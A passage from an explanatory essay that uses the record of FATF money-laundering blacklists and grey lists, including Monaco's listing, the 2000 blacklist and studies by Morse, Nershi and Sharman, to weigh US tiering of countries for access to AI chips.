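# What country blacklists show about tiering nations for access to AI computing power

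## How country lists and compute tiers work

Governments and international bodies publish country blacklists to name states that fall short of some standard and to warn anyone who does business with them. They usually hope that embarrassment and lost trade will push those states to reform. The best-studied example comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF has named countries with weak controls against these crimes since 2000, long enough for researchers to study what happened afterwards to those countries' laws, banks and politics.

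The United States now sorts countries too, for access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Countries that get the same terms form a tier. A US rule of January 2025 put every country into one of three tiers, but the government withdrew it that May. In November 2026 the Commerce Department named five countries as diversion risks, meaning places where chips pass to buyers the rules exclude, and began to require licences for sales there. In principle, a tier could give a government a reason to adopt standards it otherwise wouldn't, as FATF wants its lists to do. It could also cause resentment and smuggling. Chip tiers are too new to have much of a record, so the older lists are the best evidence available.

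### Monaco's way on and off the grey list

The leaders of the G7 countries created FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. According to *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, the sixteen founding members agreed the next year on 40 Recommendations, which remain the core of the standard. They cover criminal law, banks' duty to know their customers and report suspicious payments, investigators' powers, and cooperation across borders. Members added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. FATF now has 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply the same standard to most of the rest of the world. The Recommendations are not a treaty, and FATF cannot fine a country that ignores them.

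Monaco, a city-state with a large banking and property sector, went through the whole process between 2022 and 2026. It started with a mutual evaluation, a peer review in which experts from other countries read the laws, visit, and question officials and bankers. The experts rate technical compliance, which is whether the laws and offices required by each Recommendation exist. They separately rate effectiveness, which is whether the system gets results, against eleven "Immediate Outcomes".

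MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, evaluated Monaco. Its assessors finished their visit in March 2022, and it published the report in January 2023, according to Csúri's *MONEYVAL* (2023). Monaco's problem was its effectiveness ratings. According to MONEYVAL's *Fifth Round Mutual Evaluation Report* (2022), Monaco had imposed penalties for money laundering only once and had made very few confiscations. Its courts also interpreted the rule of dual criminality (the act must be a crime in both countries) so narrowly that they refused half of extradition requests, according to MONEYVAL's *Monaco should step up its efforts to investigate and prosecute money laundering* (2023).

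Under current FATF procedures, assessed countries get a fair hearing. Each country comments on two drafts of its report, meets the assessors in person to discuss disputed points, and makes an opening statement at the plenary, the meeting of all members. The plenary typically spends three to four hours on each report.

Bad enough marks send a country to FATF's International Co-operation Review Group, which prepares the listings. FATF's *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds for the round of evaluations that included Monaco. Any one of these results was enough:

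- "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations;
- the same marks on three or more of six core Recommendations, which include the money laundering offence itself and the duty to check customers;
- low effectiveness on six or more of the eleven outcomes;
- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more, with at least two lows.

FATF also reviews countries that a member or regional body nominates because of a specific risk, and countries that do not take part in the regional bodies or withhold their evaluation results.

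A country that comes under review because of its evaluation has a year to fix the problems before FATF can publicly name it. Jean Castellini, then Monaco's finance minister, told NEWS.MC that Monaco had 12 months to act and would submit a follow-up report in March 2024. Monaco did not fix enough in that time, and in June 2024 it made the "high-level political commitment" that FATF requires of every country under review, agreed to an action plan, and was placed on the grey list.

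From then on Monaco reported to a Joint Group, a panel of FATF and regional members that meets the countries under review three times a year (FATF, 2025). Its fourth progress report went to the June 2026 plenary (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*), and FATF made an initial finding that Monaco had "substantially completed" its plan. FATF (2026) credited it with a better understanding of the risk from tax fraud committed abroad, more requests to other countries to trace and seize assets, tougher sanctions, a fully resourced financial intelligence unit, more investigating judges and prosecutors, and more seizures of suspect property. Several of these address failings in the evaluation fairly directly, but they are mostly measures of activity, and none shows how much dirty money still passes through Monaco.

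The one remaining step was a visit. Before removing any country, FATF sends a team to check that the reforms are working in practice and that politicians still back them. This is its main guard against ceremonial compliance, where a country adopts the required laws and offices but carries on as before. If the visit goes well, the plenary decides on removal by consensus, as it does for every listing, which leaves some room for diplomacy. According to *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026), FATF removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, after 28 months on the list and more than four and a half years after the assessors' earlier visit.

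### What each list asks of banks

FATF has no authority over any bank. It calls on governments, and governments write the duties into law.

The grey list covers countries with serious deficiencies that have agreed to fix them under increased monitoring. FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence for these countries. In these extra checks, a bank typically asks where a customer's money came from, gets senior approval for the relationship and watches the account more closely. FATF asks governments to consider its findings when they analyse risk. It also says its standards do not envisage de-risking, in which banks drop whole countries or classes of client without judging each one's risk.

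The blacklist covers countries that FATF considers high-risk. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* urges every country to require enhanced due diligence for them and, in the most serious cases, to apply countermeasures, which can include restrictions on any business with the listed country.

British law now follows this division closely. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 firms have had to apply enhanced checks automatically only to dealings with blacklisted countries. Until then the duty covered grey-listed countries too. Firms must still apply the checks wherever they find a high risk for other reasons, which can include a country's weak controls.

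The European Union is stricter. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes the Commission's mandate to identify high-risk countries itself. EU law requires banks to apply enhanced checks to the countries the Commission names. Monaco is still on the EU list, and Brodie notes that it will stay there until the Commission formally decides to remove it.

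The grey list carries few legal penalties of its own. Much of any harm it does must therefore come from banks and investors choosing to withdraw business (market enforcement) or from the loss of standing that comes with being named (stigma). FATF relies on this pressure, and says its public warnings press countries to reform "in order to maintain their position in the global economy". That is in tension with its advice against de-risking, since a bank that fully followed the advice would remove part of the pressure.

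### The 2024 criteria and the lists as they stand

For years critics complained that the grey list fell hardest on poor countries with small banks, which play little part in the world's flow of dirty money. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria. A country that meets the thresholds for referral now gets priority for review if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income (unless it has two banks or fewer), or if its financial sector holds more than $10 billion in broad money, up from an earlier guideline of $5 billion. Countries on the United Nations' list of least developed countries are not given priority unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and those that do enter the process can get two years of observation instead of one. FATF (2024) expected the change to cut the number of low-capacity countries on its lists by as much as half in the coming cycle.

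Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, thought this covered only part of the problem. He argued in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should also hold the big financial centres that "facilitate global illicit flows" to higher standards.

The new criteria apply only to the round of evaluations that began in 2024. That round runs on a six-year cycle, and FATF (2022) gives countries three years after an evaluation to fix what it found. Today's grey list is therefore still largely a product of the old rules. It held 22 names in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). At the October plenary FATF removed four of them: Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased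 Monitoring List* (2026), which relays a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, mentions no additions. That leaves 18:

- **Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, Kenya, South Sudan
- **Americas:** Bolivia, Haiti, Venezuela, the British Virgin Islands
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Vietnam
- **Europe and the Middle East:** Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria, Yemen

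Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on the grey list with a warning about slow reform. The blacklist did not change. FATF still calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only enhanced due diligence for Burma.

By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories and removed 85 of them after reforms. FATF's *"Black and grey" lists* presents this record as proof that the process works. The figures show that listed countries usually finish their action plans, but not how many would have reformed anyway or whether less money was laundered as a result.

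### Chips, licences and TPP

Developers train and run advanced AI models on chips that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. They install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which have the power, cooling and fast internal networks to make them work as one machine. People in the field call the resulting processing power compute. Data centres rent out compute over the internet, which lets customers use chips they don't own. A company in one country can train a model on chips in another, so diversion can mean passing on the use of a chip as well as the chip itself.

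Washington can control exports of most leading AI chips because US companies, above all Nvidia, design them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need an export licence for which destinations. A licence is a permit to send particular goods to a particular recipient, often with conditions on how the recipient uses them. The rules also cover chips that factories in Taiwan make to American designs, and chips that a buyer wants to resell.

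BIS can vary its licensing terms by country. It can waive the licence requirement, require a licence but usually grant it, weigh each application on its merits, or presume refusal. The tightest chip controls apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

To decide which chips to control, BIS needs a measure of how powerful a chip is. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which the export rules define as

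TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip uses. Most chips can do about twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so the formula also multiplies by bit length to keep a chip from scoring higher just because its arithmetic is less precise.

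The fastest version of the Nvidia H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, does about 494.7 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives 2 × 494.7 × 16, or roughly 15,800, which is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip does twice as many steps on numbers half as long. Calculations based on Nvidia's data sheet may give double this figure, because the headline numbers there assume a shortcut that skips zeros, which BIS does not count.

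TPP can be added across chips, so a government can use it to set a cap for a company or a whole country. A thousand H100s, for example, total about 15.8 million TPP. The measure is rough because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but runs large models considerably faster.

Compute tiers differ from FATF's lists in two ways. The government that draws up the tiers also controls chip exports, so it does not have to rely on banks to penalize countries, as FATF does. But US export law does not require BIS to evaluate a country, agree an action plan with it or promise it better terms once it has reformed.

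### Security standards and safety standards

A government that wants better access to chips might adopt security standards, safety standards or both, and people often confuse the two. Security standards protect chips and models from theft and diversion. They cover who can enter a data centre, whether the operator can account for every chip, who is renting the compute, and how well the operator guards a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Safety standards cover how developers test and release models, including whether anyone checks before release that a model will not help a user make a biological weapon, and whom the developer must tell when something goes wrong.

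A country can have strict rules on AI security and none on AI safety, or the reverse. Export officials have reason to care about security, because diverting chips defeats the purpose of export controls. But a badly tested model in a well-guarded building may not break any export rule. Evidence that chip tiers improve security would therefore be weak evidence that they can improve safety.

### Four conditions for a list that works

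These lists can change what a government does only if being listed harms it. The harm may be more expensive loans, lost access to chips, or embarrassment.

The harm from being listed also has to reach people who can change the law. When banks cut off a listed country, some of the harm falls on migrants who can no longer send money home cheaply. Finance ministers usually listen to their country's largest bank but rarely to these migrants.

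Reform has to be feasible and rewarded with removal from the list. Monaco could afford more judges, and it left the list four months after FATF accepted that the work was substantially done. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021. All its deadlines have passed, and FATF acknowledges the "challenging social, economic and security situation" in which Haiti is trying to carry out its plan. A country in a low compute tier because of its location or alliances may not move up even if it reforms.

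Finally, evading the standard has to be harder or more expensive than meeting it, or countries will be tempted to evade. A listed country can pass laws it does not enforce. A country short of chips can look for smugglers, rent compute abroad or buy from another supplier. The cases below can be read against these four conditions, starting with the list FATF published in 2000.

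## The first FATF blacklist, 2000 to 2006

FATF had no public lists for its first ten years. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, note that in 1991 its members could not agree even on a white list of countries with strong controls. Members relied on peer review and a Recommendation to be cautious with banks from countries that fell short. FATF eventually worked out how to warn, name and possibly expel a country because two members, Austria and Turkey, kept ignoring the standards. Austria dropped one of its bank secrecy laws under threat of expulsion.

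Non-members were harder to persuade. FATF and the G7 offered them technical help, and many changed their laws. But small countries with large financial sectors had a strong incentive to refuse, because the standards threatened their financial secrecy (Nershi, 2021, *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*). In February 2000 FATF published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories". They covered weak bank regulation, excessive secrecy, company law that hid the real owners, obstacles to foreign investigators, and a lack of staff and money for fighting money laundering. FATF also published a list of possible countermeasures, ranging from warnings to banks to full economic sanctions.

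FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* describes the procedure. Members chose which countries to review on the basis of their own experience. Four regional groups of members compared each country's laws with the criteria, sent it a draft report and met its officials, and then the plenary adopted the report. FATF reviewed 47 countries and territories in two rounds and listed 23 of them:

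- **2000 (15):** the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, the Cook Islands, Dominica, Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue, Panama, the Philippines, Russia, St Kitts and Nevis, St Vincent and the Grenadines
- **2001 (8):** Burma, Egypt, Grenada, Guatemala, Hungary, Indonesia, Nigeria, Ukraine

FATF listed 23 countries in total, according to its own record and a count of the names in Nershi's table, though some studies give totals as low as 21 or as high as 24. FATF reviewed no new countries after 2001. It removed the listed ones as they reformed, and by October 2006 none remained.

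### Why FATF stopped

Many small countries thought the process was rigged. FATF did not review its own members, and Nershi writes that such a review would have forced it to list Switzerland and Luxembourg. FATF also held listed countries to stricter rules than its members followed. To get off the list, the Bahamas had to license all its financial institutions, which no FATF member required at home. A representative of Antigua, which FATF never listed, complained that "a handful of rich countries" had no right to dictate standards to everyone else.

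These complaints mattered once FATF needed help from an organisation in which poorer countries had a voice. In 2002 it was asking the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to carry out some of its evaluations. IMF board members from developing countries argued that blacklisting was unfair and did not belong in an institution that works by consensus and voluntary participation. The IMF agreed to help only if FATF stopped blacklisting, and FATF accepted. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, the World Bank also strongly criticised the practice.

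So FATF gave up a blacklist it considered successful because it wanted the cooperation of a body that objected to the list. The US government can list a country for chip diversion without such consent, but it does need other governments' help to catch smugglers.

### Liechtenstein, the Philippines and Nauru

Most of the first fifteen gave in fast. By Nershi's account, the four biggest offshore centres (the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama) quickly met all of FATF's demands, and seven more countries made major concessions. Niue, the Philippines and St Vincent did enough to avoid sanctions, but Nauru did not.

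Liechtenstein is a useful case because it faced two blacklists in the same period, one from FATF and one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that was campaigning against tax havens. Patrick Emmenegger and Katrin Eggenberger of the University of St. Gallen compare the two in IFC Review's *How Credible Are Tax Haven Blacklists?*. Liechtenstein gave way quickly to FATF, which accused it of facilitating money laundering and threatened severe sanctions. It was slower and more combative when the OECD accused it of harmful tax practices but threatened little.

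The Philippines complied in part and under protest. FATF listed it in June 2000 and gave it until the end of September 2001 to pass an adequate law or face further countermeasures. Its congress convened to pass one as the deadline approached. FATF rejected the text before the president signed it, and the president sent it back to congress for urgent amendment. One senator protested, "I thought the Philippines is a Republic, not a commonwealth." The country avoided sanctions but stayed on the list until 2005.

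Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had licensed hundreds of banks that existed only on paper. It was slow to respond to both FATF and the OECD until the United States and other FATF members imposed what were, according to Nershi, full economic sanctions. Nauru also became an early test of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. The act allows the US Treasury to cut a foreign country's banks off from American ones. Emmenegger and Eggenberger write that the United States penalised Nauru partly to deter other countries.

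Nauru then overhauled its laws, and FATF removed it from the blacklist in 2005. The two researchers say its association with money laundering was still holding back its economy years later. That may be so, but Nauru had also used up most of its phosphate, its one big export, so it would probably have struggled anyway.

### Sharman's case for stigma

The political scientist Jason Sharman argues that the label itself does the harm. He treats blacklisting as a speech act, a statement that changes something because of who makes it, like a jury's guilty verdict. In his account, once FATF has called a place non-cooperative, foreign bankers view it with suspicion. Local banks and officials expect to lose business, so a list can lead them to press for reform before any money has moved.

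Sharman drew on interviews, press reports, official documents and financial data on seven tax havens, plus Austria and Switzerland. According to Nershi's summary, he found that centres that relied mainly on business from institutions suffered significant losses, while those with more private clients suffered little. This makes sense, since a large bank or fund has a reputation to protect, while a private client may mostly want discretion. Case-Ruchala and Nance note that Sharman also identified delays as a harm, since extra scrutiny slows down every payment.

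His best example may be Singapore, which refused to let some Liechtenstein banks open branches because of the OECD's list. That list carried no sanctions, so no government had ordered Singapore to do anything, and the harm to the banks came from the label itself.

A blacklist can also bring bad publicity to a country that isn't on it. According to *Blacklisting*, an article on the first reactions to the list, a number of news outlets confused Dominica with the Dominican Republic and reported that FATF had named the latter. The Dominican Republic therefore got some of the bad publicity without any of the official checks, which could in principle help show the effect of publicity alone. However, a banking crisis there soon afterwards would make any effect very hard to find.

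### What listing cost

Nershi tried to measure the damage with the synthetic control method, which compares each listed country with a weighted mix of unlisted countries. The weights are chosen so that the mix resembles the listed country in the years before listing. Any gap that opens between the two after listing is the estimated effect of the list.

The study uses data from 1990 to 2014 and draws its stand-ins from 165 unlisted countries, matched on how much of the economy came from farming, trade and services. It measures the effect on income per head (GDP per capita), which Nershi calls a hard test because usually only something as large as a financial crisis visibly changes it.

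Three of the nine listed countries in the sample fell behind their stand-ins. Income per head after listing averaged 19% below the estimate in the Bahamas, 10% below in Dominica and 4% below in Israel. Israel took ten years to catch up, and the other two had not caught up when the data ended. Egypt, Guatemala, Hungary, Nigeria, Panama and St Vincent showed little difference.

A 19% loss is very large for about a year on a list, and the list may not have caused all of it. The method treats anything else that hit the Bahamas but not its stand-in as an effect of listing, and the Bahamas depends heavily on American tourists, who travelled less after September 2001. The Bahamas also got off the list by tightening its rules, which would have driven away any customers who had come for the secrecy, even without a blacklist.

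Nershi's working hypothesis is that listing does the most harm to countries with large service sectors. The Bahamas fits, since services made up 71% of its economy before listing. Panama fits less well, because its share was 68% and it had no measurable loss. Dominica and St Vincent are nearby islands with almost identical shares of about 60%, but only Dominica fell behind. Nershi also thinks the countries that suffered most reformed fastest, but Panama got off the list as early as the Bahamas did, despite losing nothing measurable.

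The sample also lacks the jurisdictions that would be most useful for testing Sharman's argument. Nine listed jurisdictions, including Liechtenstein, the Cayman Islands and Nauru, had no usable data. Nershi left out five more, including Russia and the Philippines, because a war, a financial crisis or the Soviet collapse would have obscured any effect of the list.

In a 2009 study of tax havens, Robert Kudrle used international banking statistics to test whether listing affected what banks and others in each haven owed and were owed across borders. After listing, these sums fell in some cases and rose in others, and Kudrle concluded that investors probably relied on things other than the lists. Nershi objects that Kudrle studied the FATF and OECD lists together, so the weaker OECD list may have diluted the result. Later studies of capital flows have disagreed as well.

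A listing may cause a rise by attracting investors who want to avoid strict regulation, since it shows them where to go. The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* describes this possible effect as a "stigma paradox".

### Stigma or fear of loss?

Sharman's argument is difficult to test because the stigma he describes works through the fear of financial loss. Local bankers press for reform because they expect customers to leave. If they win reforms early, few customers leave, so Kudrle's mixed results don't refute him. But a government that didn't care about its reputation and only feared sanctions would behave in much the same way.

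Some officials seem to have minded the label for its own sake. Nearly all the listed states objected to being grouped with the others on the list, and Nershi reports that they considered an association with crime much worse than being called a tax haven. Liechtenstein responded faster to FATF than to the OECD, but FATF's list carried both the more shameful accusation and the more serious threat, and either could explain the difference.

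The Philippines had been blacklisted for well over a year before its congress rushed to pass a reform law, and it did so only when a deadline for countermeasures was about to expire. Nauru, also blacklisted, made reforms only after sanctions began. Judging by this timing, the label alone seems to have been too weak to prompt reform in either case, although neither country had the kind of respectable institutional business that Sharman thinks is most sensitive to blacklisting.

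A second study, Nershi's *Testing Money Laundering's Economic Costs* (2021), examines whether countries suffer economically when newspapers report a major money laundering case. In one such case, an estimated €200 billion of dirty money passed through a single branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. The study found no measurable harm to national economies and no fall in the share prices of the financial institutions involved. Bad publicity about dirty money therefore seems not to be enough to hurt a country, which is some evidence against a simple version of the stigma argument. The evidence is limited because a scandal at one bank is a different accusation from an official finding against a whole country, and because Denmark's reputation can withstand more damage than Dominica's.

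Nershi's own explanation is economic coercion by powerful states, rather than shame or market enforcement. At a minimum, FATF members issued advisories requiring their banks to make extra checks on every transaction involving a listed country. A bank that then dropped its customers there may have done so to avoid paperwork rather than to protect its reputation. Some members went further, and Argentina kept its restrictions on countries for years after FATF had delisted them. Nershi also cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's account of a meeting at the US Treasury, where American and allied officials went through a listed country's new law line by line and its representative promised to amend whatever they found unclear.

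On the whole, coercion explains the record better, though it can't account for Singapore. It also makes the first blacklist a closer match for chip licensing than the grey list is, since governments impose the penalty themselves with both the blacklist and chip licensing. Coercion mostly produced legislation. Fear of being listed led other reluctant countries to pass anti-money-laundering laws, and many poor countries set up the offices that FATF's standards require. Niger, one of the poorest countries in the world, staffed a financial intelligence unit to receive reports of suspicious payments, but the unit had received none after 18 months.

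## The grey list and changes in law

Governments backed the first blacklist with sanctions. The grey list, which FATF has published since February 2010, carries few penalties, yet many new laws followed it. Laws against financing terrorism are the clearest example. Most of the money for the attacks of September 2001 moved through ordinary bank transfers that no bank flagged. Fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to fund terrorists at the time, and many of the laws passed soon afterwards had large gaps. About 20 countries had a strong law in 2009, compared with more than 100 in 2015.

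These figures come from Julia Morse, a political scientist and former FBI intelligence analyst. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she gives the grey list much of the credit.

### How a list could lead to a law

Morse calls the process unofficial market enforcement. When FATF names a country, foreign banks check payments to and from it more closely, charge more for them, or stop handling them. The country's own banks lose business, so they lobby their government to satisfy FATF, and parliament passes the required laws.

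Banks abroad react because the law requires them to check risky customers more closely but doesn't specify which customers are risky. Fines for weak controls came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered has had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore score their customers with risk models, and a customer's country is one of the main inputs. FATF's list suits these models well because it comes from a respected body and uses fixed thresholds.

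The banks' lobbying is surprising because banks seldom ask for more regulation. According to Morse, senior politicians have often never heard of FATF until the national banking association explains what the listing will cost. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), Zerden, a former US Treasury official, draws out Morse's point that a listed government can't get FATF to stop banks from leaving, because FATF never told them to leave. By contrast, a government unhappy with its terms for buying chips can complain directly to Washington.

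Lobbyists can use the threat of grey-listing as long as people believe that listing will harm the economy. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, notes that businesses and civil society groups have used this threat to press governments to comply. Governments have also used it to weaken opposition to laws they already wanted. Other researchers dispute Morse's estimate that cross-border bank lending falls after listing, but a finance minister can win a vote with a forecast of economic harm even if the forecast is wrong.

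### Morse's test

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse tests whether listing led countries to make terrorist financing a crime. The analysis covers 2010 to the middle of the decade and uses a duration model, which estimates how quickly countries without a strong law adopt one and how much listing changes that pace.

Within 60 months, an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of adopting a strong law, while almost all listed countries adopted one. Morse also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. These results are consistent if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption. If a quarter of unlisted countries adopt a law within five years, about 90% of countries adopting at eight times that rate would do so in the same period.

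In 2009 none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. By the end of the period the listed countries were well ahead of the unlisted ones, and some had overtaken Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed.

This is good evidence that the whole process produces laws, but weaker evidence that banks are the reason. A listed country also has an action plan to finish and progress reports to file. Unlisted countries face much less of this, so the comparison can't separate the effect of banks from the effect of FATF's supervision.

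The best evidence for the role of banks is that countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, as we would expect if market pressure drove compliance. But those countries may also have had more capable finance ministries, which would have helped them legislate quickly anyway.

### Listing and the threat of worse

Morse's two main case studies are Thailand and the Philippines. FATF listed Thailand in 2010 and moved it to a more serious category in February 2012 because Thailand was making too little progress. That year the Thai newspaper *The Nation* reported that the private sector was pressing for a solution. Parliament passed a law against terrorist financing early in 2013, and FATF removed Thailand from the list that June.

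The Philippines, which had left the first blacklist in 2005, was back on a FATF list in 2010. Lending by foreign banks hardly changed at first, but dropped sharply once the country had been listed for some time and FATF was threatening to move it to a higher list. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos abroad. The economy depends heavily on these payments, and the companies that handle them became important advocates of reform. Congress passed a law against terrorist financing in June 2012, and the country left the list at the same time as Thailand.

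In both countries, the law came after FATF had threatened more serious consequences. The same thing happened in Turkey, a FATF member that was slow to act until FATF threatened to suspend its membership. Afghanistan was already on the grey list when National Public Radio reported in June 2014 that the country had to pass a money laundering law or face the blacklist. Reuters reported the same year that China had halted dollar dealings with Afghan banks. Afghanistan passed the law that summer. Morse cites both reports in the 2020 book version of the article.

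These cases suggest that countries respond to the grey list partly because they have reason to expect a harsher listing if they ignore it.

The threat of listing can also push countries to change their laws before FATF names anyone. One official told Jason Sharman that, for politicians, fear of the blacklist was like "a gun to the head". Countries that fix their problems during the year's grace before listing count as unlisted in a comparison like Morse's, even if they passed their laws only to avoid being named. The comparison could therefore understate the whole system's effect, even as it overstates how much publishing the list adds.

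### Laws on paper

Zerden regrets that Morse does not test whether the new laws reduce illicit finance, a gap Morse acknowledges. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with FATF's requirement to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank and from the law firm behind the Panama Papers exposed major lapses in enforcement.

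The record on terrorist financing, the crime that Morse studied, is similar. Most countries now have a law against it, but FATF's 2025 review found that 69% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting the crime, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

Nkechikwu Valerie Azinge-Egbiri argues in *Regulating and Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2021) that some of this is deliberate, and that countries in sub-Saharan Africa listed by FATF project compliance to the outside world while doing little about illicit finance at home. This ceremonial compliance is sensible if a government cares about access to foreign banks but has more urgent uses for its police and judges.

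But a government that is trying and failing would look much the same from outside. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, find that how far a country complies depends mainly on its wealth and size. They think this is probably because building the system has a large fixed cost. A poor country with an idle financial intelligence unit may be only pretending to comply, or it may lack the money to run the unit. Training and funding could help in the second case but would do little in the first.

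### What sellers of shell companies and banks did

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman tested practice directly by posing as customers. Their first experiment concerned shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns money. FATF's standards require that authorities can find a company's real owner. The team invented 21 international consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up such companies, reaching more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, according to Sharman's summary of *Global Shell Games*. Some of the consultants seemed harmless, and others looked like corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the emails.

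*Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) reports that firms did not ask for certified photo identification in about half their replies, and asked for no photo identification at all in a quarter. Firms were wary of apparent terrorist financiers but otherwise treated risky and safe customers much alike. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) adds that firms complied less often when offered a premium, and that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Firms offered anonymous companies less often when the email mentioned the US tax authority, which suggests that they feared a regulator more than an international standard.

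Firms' behavior had almost no relation to their country's FATF rating, which is a problem for anyone who uses the ratings to measure practice. The emails captured only each firm's first reply, and some firms may have asked for documents later, but that would not explain why the relation was so weak.

One result suggests that blacklisting works. Firms in well-known tax havens applied the rules much more strictly than firms in the rich countries of the OECD. Havens had been the main targets of the earlier lists, and the three researchers have argued elsewhere that FATF's blacklisting led the havens to make their firms comply. If so, pressure on a small jurisdiction with a concentrated industry can change what firms do as well as what the law requires. The experiment can't prove this, because nobody sent the same emails before the blacklist.

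ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes the second experiment, in which the team set up 12 real companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles signalled secrecy, those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled corruption, and a company and a trust from Pakistan signalled terrorist financing. Australian and New Zealand companies served as the comparison. The team also varied the companies' stated annual revenue from $500,000 to $30 million.

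Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The money on offer made just as little difference. The researchers suggest that banks may follow routines rather than weigh risk against reward each time.

This fits poorly with Morse's theory, in which banks pay close attention to a customer's country. The exception was terrorist financing, where more banks refused or failed to reply. They tended to turn such customers away without investigating them, which is closer to de-risking than to careful checking. Banks could also ignore country risk when opening an account for an unknown company but act on it when lending to a foreign bank, since these are different decisions.

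### FATF's ratings for laws and results

FATF's own evaluations also show a wide gap between law and practice. FATF (2022) compared the results of 120 evaluations in its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*. It found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. The ratings for results were far lower:

- 52% had adequate laws on identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were substantially effective at it;
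- 10% supervised banks and other firms effectively;
- 97% had low or moderate effectiveness at getting the private sector to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing.

FATF complained that many countries still took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. The gap between countries' ratings for laws and for effectiveness is partly due to timing, though. FATF updated the ratings for laws as countries reported reforms, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, some of them several years old, so a country that had improved both could get credit only for its laws.

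More recent figures are narrower in scope. NGM's *About the FATF*, which summarises FATF's annual report for 2024–25, says technical compliance now exceeds 75% in every major area of FATF's work. Eleven grey-listed countries had notably improved their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering, and 15 had improved supervision and how private firms applied the rules. By FATF's account, then, some listed countries do more than change their laws.

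It is much harder to establish whether crime falls as a result. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder, but researchers can count terrorist attacks. Morse finds fewer and less deadly attacks after countries adopt comprehensive laws, but warns that this is only a correlation. Jessica Davis found a less encouraging result in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025). Davis related terrorism in each country to whether the country had been on a FATF list three years earlier, controlling for factors such as autocracy and the quality of regulation. Terrorism was still increasing in listed countries, and this result was statistically significant in seven of eight models.

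Davis calls the finding preliminary, and it does not show that listing makes terrorism worse. FATF is more likely to list countries with serious security problems, and those problems can easily last longer than three years. Still, neither result gives much reason to assume that a better law has made a country safer.

### Charities and critics

Some governments have used the new powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Under FATF's standards, countries should protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorist financiers, which gives a government a respectable reason to inspect charities and freeze their accounts.

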